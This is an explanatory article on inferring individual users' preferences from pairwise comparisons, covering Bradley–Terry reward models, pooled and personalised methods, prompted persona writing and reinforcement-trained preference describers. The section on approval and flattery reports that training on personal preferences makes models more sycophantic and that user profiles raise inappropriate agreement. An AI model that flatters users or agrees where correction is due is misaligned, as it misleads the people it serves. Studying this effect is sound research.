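# Inferring User Preferences from Examples: Prompting and Latent-Variable Models Compared

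## Predicting a person's choices from a few examples

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what someone likes from their past choices and use this to predict later ones. Online shops and film services have long done this with purchases and ratings. With language models, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A system that predicts these choices well can pick the answer a particular user will want from several candidates, or steer a model's training towards that user's taste.

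Suppose a user has asked an assistant how a hash table works, why a database index speeds up a search, and what causes a memory leak. Each time, the assistant showed one answer of about 40 words and one of about 120, and the user picked the shorter one. The user now asks how public-key encryption works. Answer A is 40 words long and uses terms such as "one-way function" without explaining them. Answer B is 120 words long and compares the scheme to a padlock that anyone can snap shut but only one person can open. The system must predict which answer the user will choose.

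A *comparison*, or preference pair, is a prompt with two responses and a record of the user's choice. The three comparisons already on file are the *context examples*. The encryption question is a *held-out comparison*, meaning that it comes from the same user but the system has not seen its outcome. *Preference accuracy* is the share of held-out comparisons that a system predicts correctly; guessing gives 50%. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. It assumes that each user has an unknown function that scores every answer. The task is to approximate that function from a small context set and test the approximation on a separate target set.

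### Scores, choices and averages

Many systems reach a prediction by way of a *reward model*, a model that gives a response a score, r, which should reflect how much people like it. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Training adjusts the scores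 to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If no single set of scores fits the choices, training still returns the closest fit, giving the most weight to the pairs that appear most often in the data.

The standard practice is to train a *pooled reward model*, a single model fit to everyone's comparisons with no information about who made which choice. Suppose the population consists of two groups of equal size. In one group, the short answer scores two points higher than the alternative, so members choose it 88% of the time. In the other, it scores two points lower, and members choose it 12% of the time. In the combined data the short answer wins (88 + 12) / 2 = 50% of comparisons, so the pooled model gives both answers the same score. This correctly reflects the population's split, but it can't predict any individual's choice better than chance. Always predicting the short answer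 would also be right only 50% of the time overall, since it would be right for 88% of choices in one group and 12% in the other. A system given each user's group could predict that group's usual choice and be right 88% of the time.

A small majority barely helps a system that ignores differences between users. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine that 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Such a system can always give the majority's answer and disappoint 49% of people every time, or alternate between the answers and disappoint everyone about half the time.

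With more than two answers, averaging can rank an answer first even though most users prefer another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the user's identity as "hidden context", information that affects the choice but isn't given to the model. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Suppose 55% of users rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 45% rank the medium one first, the long one second and the short one last. The short answer beats each alternative 55% of the time, so it averages 55%. The medium answer beats the short one 45% of the time and the long one every time, so it averages 72.5% and ranks first, although a majority prefer the short one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice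 Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a pull towards the compromise response that no group strongly objects to.

Training a model on many people's pooled choices may be a sensible way to pick one answer for all of them, but it ignores how strongly each person feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives poorer students of advice they depend on.

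How much personal information can add depends on how much people disagree. If everyone wanted the same thing, Barreto and colleagues note, a model that distinguishes between users would generally need more data to perform equally well. People do agree on a good deal. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people born in 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models. A pooled linear model put 65.8% of held-out pairs in the right order for about 1,300 participants. The evenly divided population is an extreme case, and on real data a personal method usually has to beat a baseline well above 50%.

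### Few examples, hidden reasons

Data on any one person are scarce. Ryan and colleagues put the usual number of context examples at 5 to 15 pairs. In their benchmark, the median user of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, supplied 7 pairs. The median PRISM user supplied 22, though several were often about the same topic. More pairs would help, but someone has to read and compare two texts to produce each one, as *PerSPL* (2026) observes. A new user has a handful of pairs at most.

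People can differ in stable ways even when there is too little data to tell how any one person differs. PRISM participants held a median of six conversations, and Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight they gave to length and several other features of an answer. But when the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. Simulated users who differed by as much as the researchers had estimated produced correlations about as low.

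People are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored memories, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They took the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Prediction accuracy can still exceed 68%. If a user picks the favoured side of each pair with probability p, independently on each occasion, the two sessions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. A predictor that always chose the favoured side would then be right 80% of the time, and somewhat less if some pairs are closer calls than others. This ceiling is only a rough estimate, because the study retested just ten people and the answer scale also allowed "about the same".

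The other difficulty would remain with a perfectly consistent user. A comparison reveals which answer the user preferred and leaves the reason out. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. In the running example the three short answers may also have been plainer, more accurate or less hedged than the long ones, and each of those explanations fits the record exactly as well as brevity does. Other comparisons would tell them apart:

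| Rival to "prefers shorter answers" | Comparison that would separate the two |
|---|---|
| Prefers plain wording | A short answer full of jargon against a longer one in everyday words |
| Prefers accuracy | A short answer with a factual mistake against a longer correct one |
| Dislikes hedging | A short answer full of caveats against a longer one that commits itself |
| Prefers brevity on technical questions only | A short and a long reply to a request for comfort after a bad day |

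In the encryption question, one answer is shorter and the other is worded more plainly, and the three context examples aren't enough to tell which the user would choose. They also can't rule out that the user has no preference about length, since someone choosing at random would have a one in eight chance of picking the shorter answer all three times.

With only a few examples, many irrelevant features can match a person's choices by chance. Suppose two answers always differ on 40 yes-or-no features, each varying independently. After three comparisons, a feature with no bearing on the choice has a 1/4 probability of being present in all three chosen answers or absent from all three, so about ten irrelevant features will fit the choices perfectly. After ten comparisons, the expected number falls below 0.1. Real features do not vary independently, though. Short answers tend to have fewer caveats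 and fewer lists, and more comparisons of the same sort will not show which of these features affects the choice.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also makes this point in terms of information. A comparison conveys at most one bit, and the reward model can fit it using any feature that happens to correlate with the choice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) systematically demonstrated the resulting failures on three benchmark tasks. The Bradley–Terry model does not solve this problem because it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas argue in *From Weights to Words* (2026). People, by contrast, find some causes more plausible than others. When told that a student chose Brown University over Penn State, they think of class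 sizes and the liberal arts, not alphabetical order.

One remedy is to ask people about their reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants a written list of the reasons a model had inferred from their choices and let them correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people), these corrections could further improve predictions of held-out choices. But it matters what people are asked. Barreto and colleagues warn that people often cannot say why they prefer one thing to another, and the PRISM data partly support this. Chen and colleagues found that participants' relative priorities among broad qualities, such as factuality or creativity, were of little use in predicting how they treated length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations, however, gave length less weight. Broad qualities are also hard to separate from length,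 since participants perceived longer answers as more factual. Many methods receive only the choices and have to infer the reasons themselves.

### Inference, then prediction

These methods share a two-step structure, which *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out for personalised text generation. The first step turns what is known about the user into a representation, z = f(examples). The second step uses z and the new prompt to write an answer in *POPI*, or to predict which of two answers the user will choose in the task discussed here. A pooled reward model is the special case in which z is the same for everyone.

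The representation z may be a text or a list of numbers. To produce a text, a language model reads the three comparisons and uses inductive reasoning, which draws a general rule from particular cases, to write a *preference description* such as "wants brief answers to technical questions and dislikes padding". An *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to say which of two responses the user would prefer, then reads the description alongside answers A and B. SynthesizeMe works this way. A list of numbers is a *latent variable*, which the method infers from the choices rather than observing directly. Variational Preference Learning (VPL, 2024) infers such a list for each user and feeds it to a reward model. The user and any language model can read a text, but generally only the model trained to use a list of numbers can interpret it.

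A toy version with two numbers shows what the inference step has to do. Suppose an answer loses *a* points for every hundred words and gains *b* points if it is in plain language, so that z = (a, b), and that the 40-word answer was the plain one in all three context examples. The short answer then leads by 0.8a + b. A user with z = (2, 0.5), who cares mainly about brevity, would choose it 89% of the time, and a user with z = (0.5, 1.5), who cares mainly about plainness, would choose it 87% of the time. The three recorded choices have a probability of 71% for the first user and 66% for the second, so they barely help distinguish the two. In the encryption question, the short answer is the obscure one, so it leads by 0.8a − b. The first user now picks answer A with probability 75%, and the second with probability 25%.

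Choosing between the two requires a prior expectation about what people tend to want. A latent-variable model has to learn this expectation from other users' comparisons, while a prompted language model already has it from general training. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that language models reliably produce reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice in words. Whether those explanations are also right for a given person has to be tested by experiment.

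### What it means to generalise

A claim that a method "generalises" can mean that it works on new prompts, new people or new kinds of situation, and success on one does not imply success on another.

The encryption question tests generalisation to new prompts for a familiar user, on a subject similar to the earlier ones. Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation when the user is one of the people whose comparisons trained the shared model. A method can achieve it by storing a separate code for each of those people, but these codes don't help it predict a new person's choices.

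An *unseen user* is someone who contributed no comparisons to the training data, so the method must build z from that person's context examples alone. Barreto and colleagues refer to generalising to such users as inter-user generalisation. In their analysis, the number of raters matters because, when it is fixed, their bound on the gap between training error and error across the population never shrinks to zero, however many comparisons each rater supplies. The bound does shrink as raters are added, in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Researchers test inter-user generalisation by keeping some users out of training entirely. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for example, divides 1,287 PRISM users into equal groups of seen and unseen users, then splits each person's data in half, using one half to learn about the user and the other for testing.

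An *out-of-domain test* uses a subject, task or kind of preference that did not occur in training. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and added conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not included. A person's preferences can change with the domain. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a person may want professional answers in technical discussions and empathetic ones in casual talk. Someone who likes 40-word answers about hash tables may want something longer and warmer after a bereavement. A method that correctly learned "prefers short answers" from the hash-table examples would predict wrongly if it applied that preference here.

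### Approval and flattery

Among the participants who returned for PRISM-X, the share whose written wishes included personalised guidance rose from 42.2% in 2023 to 49.8% in 2025. But a model fitted to one person's approval may learn to flatter that person, which researchers call sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues found that training on PRISM preferences, whether pooled or personal, raised sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale. They also found that participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after adjusting for length.

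*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons and found only a weak preference for the more validating answer, often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Personal information in the prompt had a clearer effect. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement (agreement where the situation called for correction) by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. An earlier study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), also linked stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in every model it tested.

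Preference accuracy does not detect this problem. If the three short answers also happened to confirm what the user already believed, "prefers to hear that they are right" fits the user's choices as well as "prefers shorter answers" does. A system that adopts the first rule gets credit for correctly predicting that the user will choose a flattering mistake over an unwelcome correction.

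## Asking a language model to work out the preference

A language model can predict a user's choices without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. All information about the user must then be in the prompt, which may contain the user's past comparisons, a description that a model has written from them, or both. This approach needs no training run for a new user, and it works with commercial models whose weights only the company can change.

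### Raw comparisons in the prompt

The simplest method, called in-context learning, copies the context examples into the prompt and adds the new pair. In the running example, the prompt would contain the three earlier questions with both answers to each, a note of which answer the user picked each time, and then the encryption question with its two answers.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for comparing two screen designs. The researchers tell the model that it is predicting one user's choices and that the earlier choices come from the same person. They list qualities to consider, such as readability and spacing, warn against favouring a design because of its position, and rule out ties. The model returns a choice, a confidence between 0 and 1, and short reasons. With no examples, the prompt contains only the new pair, which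 provides a baseline that uses no information about the user.

The list of qualities in the prompt steers the model towards certain explanations before it reads any choices. The required output also puts the reasons after the predicted choice, so they cannot influence it unless the model reasons before starting its answer.

A model may also make poor use of the examples it has. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using simulated users choosing flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user strongly or weakly preferred high or low values, or had no preference. Excluding the user with no preference on any feature leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624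 possible users. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing gives 33% accuracy.

| Predictor | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Exact calculation | 58% | 81% |

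The exact calculation starts with all 624 users equally likely and updates their probabilities after each choice. It has an advantage because it uses the exact list of possible users, but the gap still shows that the models missed much of the information in the choices. Asking them to reason step by step did not meaningfully improve their results, and neither did extending the interaction to 30 rounds. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

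### A description first, a prediction second

The alternative is to have a model write a description of the preference in one call and an LLM judge use it to make the prediction in a second. Separating the steps makes it easier to tell whether an error came from inferring the wrong preference or from applying the right one badly.

In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the two kinds of error separately in simulated household tasks. A model saw three records of a user's past behaviour and then received a vague instruction, such as to prepare an apple, in a new room. It had to plan actions that followed the user's unstated preference about where things go or what to do first. In the 2026 revision, GPT-5.5 read the records as written logs. Its plans averaged 14.0 edits from the correct sequence of actions when it planned directly from the logs, 7.5 when it first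 put the preference into words, and 5.0 when it was given the true preference.

Xu and colleagues found that telling models to infer the user's preference helped substantially, even when the models output only the plan. Having them also state the preference brought a smaller further gain, which was largest for rules about the order of tasks. The setting favours descriptions in words, because each simulated user follows a rule that fits in a short sentence.

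Real preferences may not fit neatly into a short description. "Prefers short answers" does not specify how short, or whether the user would accept a 60-word answer if it included a good analogy. The raw examples at least show that the user chose about 40 words over about 120.

### Propose, test and refine

If a description is wrong, the examples may reveal it. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, built a procedure around this idea and tried it on abstract puzzles, mainly with GPT-4. Later comparisons of preference-inference methods include a version of it under the name LMInductReason. It works as a loop:

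1. The model reads the examples and proposes up to five rules.
2. A program applies every rule to every example and counts the correct outputs.
3. The rule with the most correct outputs goes forward. If it fails on some examples, the model receives those examples, with the expected output and the output the rule produced, and proposes new rules.

The loop ends when a rule fits all the examples or after three rounds. Suppose the list 2, 5, 9 becomes 2, and the list 1, 4, 3 becomes 1. "Keep the smallest number" fits both. If 6, 3, 8 then becomes 6, the rule fails, and the model can revise it to "keep the first number".

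Qiu and colleagues compared the loop with simply asking GPT-4 for the answers. The table gives the share of puzzles in which every new case came out right:

| Puzzle | Direct answers | Propose, test and refine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which objects set off a machine | 28.0% | 59.0% |
| Translating a small invented language | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Working out operations on lists of numbers | 39.6% | 61.2% |
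| Transforming small coloured grids | 13.8% | 14.6% |

On the coloured grids, direct answers were better when the researchers counted individual cases, at 33.1% against 18.7%.

The results depended on the program that applied the rules. When GPT-4 had to apply its own rules, performance dropped on all four kinds of puzzle. For the invented language, the share of fully solved puzzles fell from more than 80% to almost zero. GPT-4 could propose a correct rule and still fail to follow it. The model dates from June 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models follow rules.

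When a rule failed on an example, GPT-4 tended to keep the original idea and add an exception for that example, which is also relevant to inferring preferences. In one case, it changed "remove the value 2" to a rule to remove 6 if the list contained it and otherwise remove 2. Such repairs did not lead to the right rule when the first idea was entirely wrong. Corrupting one of eight examples also lowered GPT-4's performance substantially, and warning it that some examples might be wrong only partly helped. Corrupted examples lowered people's performance too, but by less.

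Preferences are harder to test than these puzzles. No program can determine which of two answers is worded more plainly, so a language model has to apply the rule as well as propose it. People are also inconsistent. If a user follows the rule "prefers shorter answers" 80% of the time, the rule is correct but has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of fitting five out of five examples. A loop that requires a perfect fit would reject the rule in the other two thirds of cases, or change it to something like "prefers shorter answers, except about databases".

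Passing a test is also weaker evidence for a preference rule than for a rule about lists of numbers, because a wrong rule will pick the preferred one of two answers about half the time but will rarely produce the right list by luck.

### SynthesizeMe

SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues published in June 2025, applies a similar idea to people's choices between answers. It sorts each user's comparisons by time, then uses the first 50% as material for explanations, the next 20% as validation pairs for selecting among candidate prompts, and the last 30% to measure final accuracy. Three comparisons are too few to divide this way, so suppose the user in the running example has made four more choices, which become the validation pairs.

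**Guessing the reasons.** The model receives each of the three original pairs without the user's choice or any information about the user. It generates a possible explanation of what the user wants and predicts which answer they chose. For the hash-table question, it may describe a student who needs full detail and predict the long answer. This prediction is wrong, so the method discards the explanation. For the database question, it may describe a busy developer and predict the short answer. For the memory leak, it may predict the short answer because the long one has too many caveats. Both predictions are right, so the method keeps both explanations. The method runs ten such trials on random subsets of the pairs and keeps the set of explanations that gives the best predictions on the validation pairs.

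In a single call, the model uses the surviving explanations and the choices they explain to write a persona, which is a short description of the user. Here it might describe the user as "a working developer who wants direct technical answers and has little patience for caveats."

**Selecting examples.** The model predicts the original pairs again, now with the persona in the prompt. After another ten trials, the method keeps the set of examples that gives the highest accuracy on the validation pairs. The final prompt contains the persona and these examples. Given this prompt and the encryption question, an LLM judge would probably predict that the user prefers answer A, the 40-word one.

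That prediction would be wrong if the user had been choosing answers for their plain wording. The filter only checks whether the model picked the right answer, so a wrong explanation can pass. "Dislikes caveats" passed the filter because the user preferred the short answer, and "likes plain wording" would have passed for the same reason.

The first step also tends to discard the choices that are most informative about the individual. A model that knows nothing about the user can only predict what people in general would choose, so it is wrong mostly where this user differs from others. The step therefore discards more explanations for users with unusual tastes. The later steps can partly make up for this, since a good persona may help the model predict the unusual choices, and the final prompt can include up to four examples without explanations.

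### Choosing among candidates with four pairs

SynthesizeMe relies on validation pairs to tell good candidates from ones that score well by chance, but most users have very few. A 20% validation split is about four pairs for the median PRISM user, who has 22, and about one for the median Chatbot Arena user, who has seven.

Suppose ten candidates all guess at random, independently of one another. Each has a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 of predicting all four validation pairs correctly. The probability that at least one of them does so is

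1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48%

The best of the ten candidates gets 86% of the validation pairs right on average, but only 50% of new ones. With a single validation pair, at least one candidate almost certainly gets a perfect score. SynthesizeMe also uses the same pairs for both rounds of selection, and the chance that at least one of 20 random candidates gets a perfect score rises to 72%.

Real candidates are not random guesses, and they resemble one another because the same model produces them from overlapping examples, so ten trials offer fewer than ten independent chances of a lucky score. But four pairs are a weak test even for two candidates that differ in accuracy. If one predicts 60% of the user's choices and the other 50%, and their errors are independent, the better one scores higher 48% of the time. They tie 26% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 26% of the time.

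The pairs may also overlap. A PRISM participant who rated four answers to one question can contribute six pairs from that question, so all four validation pairs may be about the same topic.

This means that the chosen persona may have been selected by luck. It does not inflate the accuracy that Ryan and colleagues report, because they measure it on the last 30% of each user's comparisons, which are not used in the selection. More trials would make a lucky selection more likely unless the number of validation pairs also grew. With eight pairs, for example, at least one of ten random candidates would get a perfect score only 4% of the time.

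### Learning from what users write and do

A user's own work reveals more about their preferences than a choice between two answers does. A single email shows its author's greeting, tone, sentence length and use of emojis. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) infers preferences from such examples, as does its successor, PROSE (*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025).

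PREDICT and PROSE both start by having a model do a task the user has already done, following its current description of the user's preferences. Suppose the user has turned some notes into a cheerful email with two emojis, and the model's version is formal. The model compares the two texts, adds "cheerful tone, with emojis" to the description and writes the email again. If the new version is cheerful but much longer than the user's, the model adds a preference for brevity. PREDICT allows three such steps for each example, and PROSE allows five.

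The methods then split compound preferences into parts, so that they can discard a mistaken part and keep the rest. "Cheerful tone, with emojis" becomes two preferences. A model scores each preference against several of the user's texts, from −2 (the text strongly contradicts it) to +2 (the text strongly confirms it). The methods delete any preference whose average score falls below a threshold. A user who added emojis to one birthday message would therefore not get them in every email.

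The researchers tested both methods on writing emails and summaries for nine simulated users, whose texts GPT-4o wrote according to hidden preferences. They also tested PREDICT on ten simulated users who collected objects in a small grid, each with a liked and a disliked colour and shape. PREDICT's inferences came from GPT-4o, while the PROSE results are averages over GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen2.5 models. The scale runs from 0, for a model with no information about the user's preferences, to 100, for a model that receives the true ones. The researchers removed parts of each method to see how much they contributed:

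| Part of the method | Gain in PREDICT | Gain in PROSE |
|---|---|---|
| All of the comparing and refining | 9.0 points | 14.8 points |
| Several refinement steps in place of one | 4.3 points | 7.8 points |
| A new attempt after each step | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Checking preferences against several examples | 1.6 to 7.0 points, depending on the task | 1.7 points |

The second and third rows are parts of the first. Splitting compound preferences brought the inferred preferences closer in wording to the true ones and made the results more consistent from run to run, but it had no clear effect on the quality of PREDICT's texts.

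The wording of the prompts mattered more than any of these parts. PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER, an earlier method that infers a description in one step. But a one-step version of PROSE, which differs from CIPHER only in its rewritten prompts, scored 12 points below the full method, so about 21 of the 33 points came from better prompts. Performance also depended on the order of the preferences, falling by 11% on average when they were sorted by length instead of left in the order the model had listed them.

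Raw examples did better than descriptions overall. On the same scale, PROSE's descriptions scored 73, the user's own texts in the prompt scored 84, and the two together scored 88. With GPT-4o alone, descriptions did slightly better than raw examples. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that raw examples worked best for formats, such as a summary in the style of a tweet. The models tended to describe features of this style, such as emojis or one or two hashtags, without naming the format. Descriptions worked better for tone, such as being sharply critical. In a small test, 16 people preferred texts based on both sources to texts based on raw examples alone 69.4% of the time.

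Descriptions take up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the raw examples, but producing them takes a lot of computation. The full PROSE method processes and generates about six times as much text as its one-step version.

The refinement step does not carry over directly to comparisons. When a user has written an email, the model can compare any number of new attempts with it. But if the user has only chosen between two answers, nobody knows how they would have ranked a third answer written by the model, so the description can be tested only on the choices already recorded.

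### What the model expects of people

Xu and colleagues measured how far a language model's general expectations about people go by withholding the user's past behaviour. GPT-5.5 still named the right preference 50% of the time, compared with 85% when it had the three records. The contribution varied greatly with the kind of preference:

| Kind of preference | Without the user's records | With the records |
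|---|---|---|
| Where to put things and how to handle them | 82.0% | 92.5% |
| The order in which to do things | 18.7% | 78.0% |

Most people keep perishable food in the fridge, so a model can guess that a user does too without having observed them. It is much harder to guess whether the user tidies up before or after eating.

The same expectations cause errors when a user is unusual. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes, in summarizing the flight experiments, that models without special training often default to simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say earlier methods produced generic descriptions because they inferred preferences in a single step, without refinement.

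Some of this caution is justified. Suppose one user in ten reliably prefers short answers and picks them 88% of the time, while the other nine pick short and long answers equally often. After three short choices in a row, the probability that the user belongs to the first group is

0.1 × 0.88³ / (0.1 × 0.88³ + 0.9 × 0.5³) ≈ 38%

It is still more likely that the user has no preference about length. A model that writes "values clear and helpful answers" is unlikely to be wrong, because the statement fits nearly everyone and nearly every choice. For the same reason, the statement does not help predict how this user's choices will differ from other people's.

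The personas that SynthesizeMe writes show how common such statements are. PRISM participants had described in a sentence or two what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each participant's persona strongly matched that description. For personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini found a strong match in 56.1% of cases. It still found one in 46% to 47% of cases when the researchers paired participants with the persona of a randomly chosen other user. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but most of the matches would have occurred with a stranger's persona.

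More specific personas can contradict one another. The researchers had ten models write a persona for the same PRISM user. Most of the personas mention clear, practical or helpful answers, but they differ on length, the question in the running example. Llama 3.2 3B wrote that the user leans towards comprehensive discussions, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the user likes detailed information. Llama 3.1 8B, however, wrote that the user puts usefulness ahead of elaborate or overly detailed responses.

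Some of a persona's content may not come from the user. Ryan and colleagues used a program to search for the instruction that produced the most useful personas for a group of PRISM users. The instruction it found for Llama 70B is to reflect the user's appreciation for contemporary approaches, interest in art and social justice, and motivation to create positive change, whoever the user is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona for the user above mentions contemporary approaches, art, social issues and positive change. Judging by the personas, this user had talked about a kale salad, a football documentary and organised religion, so much of the shared wording probably came from the instruction.

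## Training a model to describe preferences in words

Better prompts and repeated checks can improve a description, but they don't change the model that writes it, so its descriptions of every user reflect the same tendencies. A developer can instead train the model on the choices of thousands of users, without knowing the right description for any of them. A description earns a reward when it helps predict a choice the model has not seen, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded descriptions more likely.

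*RLPF* (2024) used this idea to summarise people's activity histories for recommendations. A fixed model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, supplied the reward. The summaries also helped a different model, PaLM-2 S, but some still contained invented details or stock phrases such as "I am always up for a good recommendation". A reward for correct predictions does little to remove phrases that don't affect the predictions.

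### Imitation first, rewards second

AlignXplore, a 2025 model with 7 billion weights, reads four comparisons made by one user, writes out its reasoning and then describes the user's preferences. Its training data come from AlignX, a dataset of *constructed users*, which are artificial users whose choices come from a rule or a model's ratings. Their preferences cover 90 dimensions.

Small models describe preferences poorly when given only instructions, so training starts with imitation. A stronger model lists the qualities that could explain each choice, then uses the list to write several chains of reasoning, each with a description of the preferences. A filter keeps only those that lead a judge to the right answer on another comparison. AlignXplore learns to reproduce the remaining texts, training on 3,980 instances.

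Reinforcement learning follows, on 7,000 other instances. AlignXplore makes four attempts at each. An LLM judge reads the description with a new prompt and two responses, and the attempt earns 1 if the judge gives the preferred response the higher probability. Otherwise it earns 0, as does any attempt in the wrong format. Training then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

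Suppose the user in the running example chose answer B, the padlock explanation. Two attempts produce the description "likes plain wording" and lead the judge to B, while the other two produce "prefers short answers" and lead it to A. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the plain-wording attempts get an advantage of +1 and the short-answer attempts get −1. Training makes the reasoning and description in the successful attempts more likely. If all four attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that user.

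As with SynthesizeMe's validation pairs, a useless description can pass this test by luck. Over thousands of users in training, lucky passes largely cancel out, and the model becomes more likely to interpret comparisons in a given way only if the resulting descriptions tend to pass. After training, nothing checks whether the model's description of a new user is right.

Both stages improved the judge's accuracy on AlignX test cases, from 57.6% before training to 61.8% after imitation alone, 62.8% after reinforcement learning alone and 65.3% after both. Reinforcement learning alone produced descriptions that focused on generic qualities such as helpfulness. After both stages, descriptions more often specified what to "avoid" or "prioritize".

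### What to reward

AlignXplore also tested a reward based on response probabilities. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including each response with and without the description. An attempt earns 1 if its description raises the preferred response's probability by a larger factor than the other's. Training with this reward produced a worse model, although the reward seems closer to the eventual goal of writing answers the user will like.

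The table gives the share of cases in which each measure favoured the preferred response. P-Soups is a second set of constructed users, whose preferences about expertise, informativeness and style did not occur in training.

| Source of the description | AlignX: judge | AlignX: response probabilities | P-Soups: judge | P-Soups: response probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 57.6% | 48.6% | 51.2% | 69.9% |
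| Trained on response probabilities | 61.7% | 49.4% | 56.9% | 71.8% |
| Trained on correct judging | 65.3% | 49.3% | 62.6% | 79.0% |
| The user's true preference | 64.6% | 53.0% | 81.2% | 86.9% |

Training on correct judging did better on three of the four measures, including one based on response probabilities.

The last row suggests why. On AlignX, even the true preference moved the response probabilities in the right direction only 53.0% of the time, so a perfect description would have received the reward hardly more often than a useless one. The judge was right 64.6% of the time with the true preference and 51.4% with no description, so its reward can better separate good descriptions from useless ones. Response probabilities also depend on length and fluency, which can hide a small effect of the description. During training, the reward based on them fluctuated around 0.5, while the judging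 reward rose steadily.

### One objective for two models

POPI, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, nevertheless trains on response probabilities. Its describer writes a description z, and its generator uses z to answer a prompt x. For a response y⁺ that the user chose and a response y⁻ that they rejected, the method calculates how much more the description favours the chosen one:

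m = log [P(y⁺ | x, z) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [P(y⁻ | x, z) / P₀(y⁻ | x)]

P comes from the generator with the description, and P₀ from a frozen copy of the original generator without it. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−βm))]

where β is a scaling constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with βm as the difference between the scores.

The describer trains first, while the generator stays fixed. It writes eight descriptions for each user, and a lower loss gives a higher reward. The reward depends on how strongly the description favours the chosen response, whereas AlignXplore's reward is either 0 or 1. An optional second stage then trains the generator on the same loss, using the finished descriptions.

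Chen and colleagues show that the average loss has three parts:

loss = generator error + uncertainty without the description − informativeness of the description

Generator error is the gap between the true probability of each choice, given the description, and the probability the generator implies. Informativeness is how much the description reduces uncertainty about the choice once the prompt is known, so repeating information from the prompt does not increase it.

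In the population where half the users choose the short answer 88% of the time and the other half 12%, the two answers are equally likely without a description, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A description that identifies the user's group reduces this to 0.53 bits, so its informativeness is 0.47 bits. Suppose the generator underuses the description and implies probabilities of 70% and 30% instead of 88% and 12%. Its error is 0.13 bits, and the loss is 0.13 + 1 − 0.47 = 0.66 bits. Training the generator can remove the 0.13 bits, but not the remaining 0.53, which come from the users' own inconsistency.

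The two models' tasks still overlap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the describer can also reduce the loss by writing in whatever way suits this particular generator.

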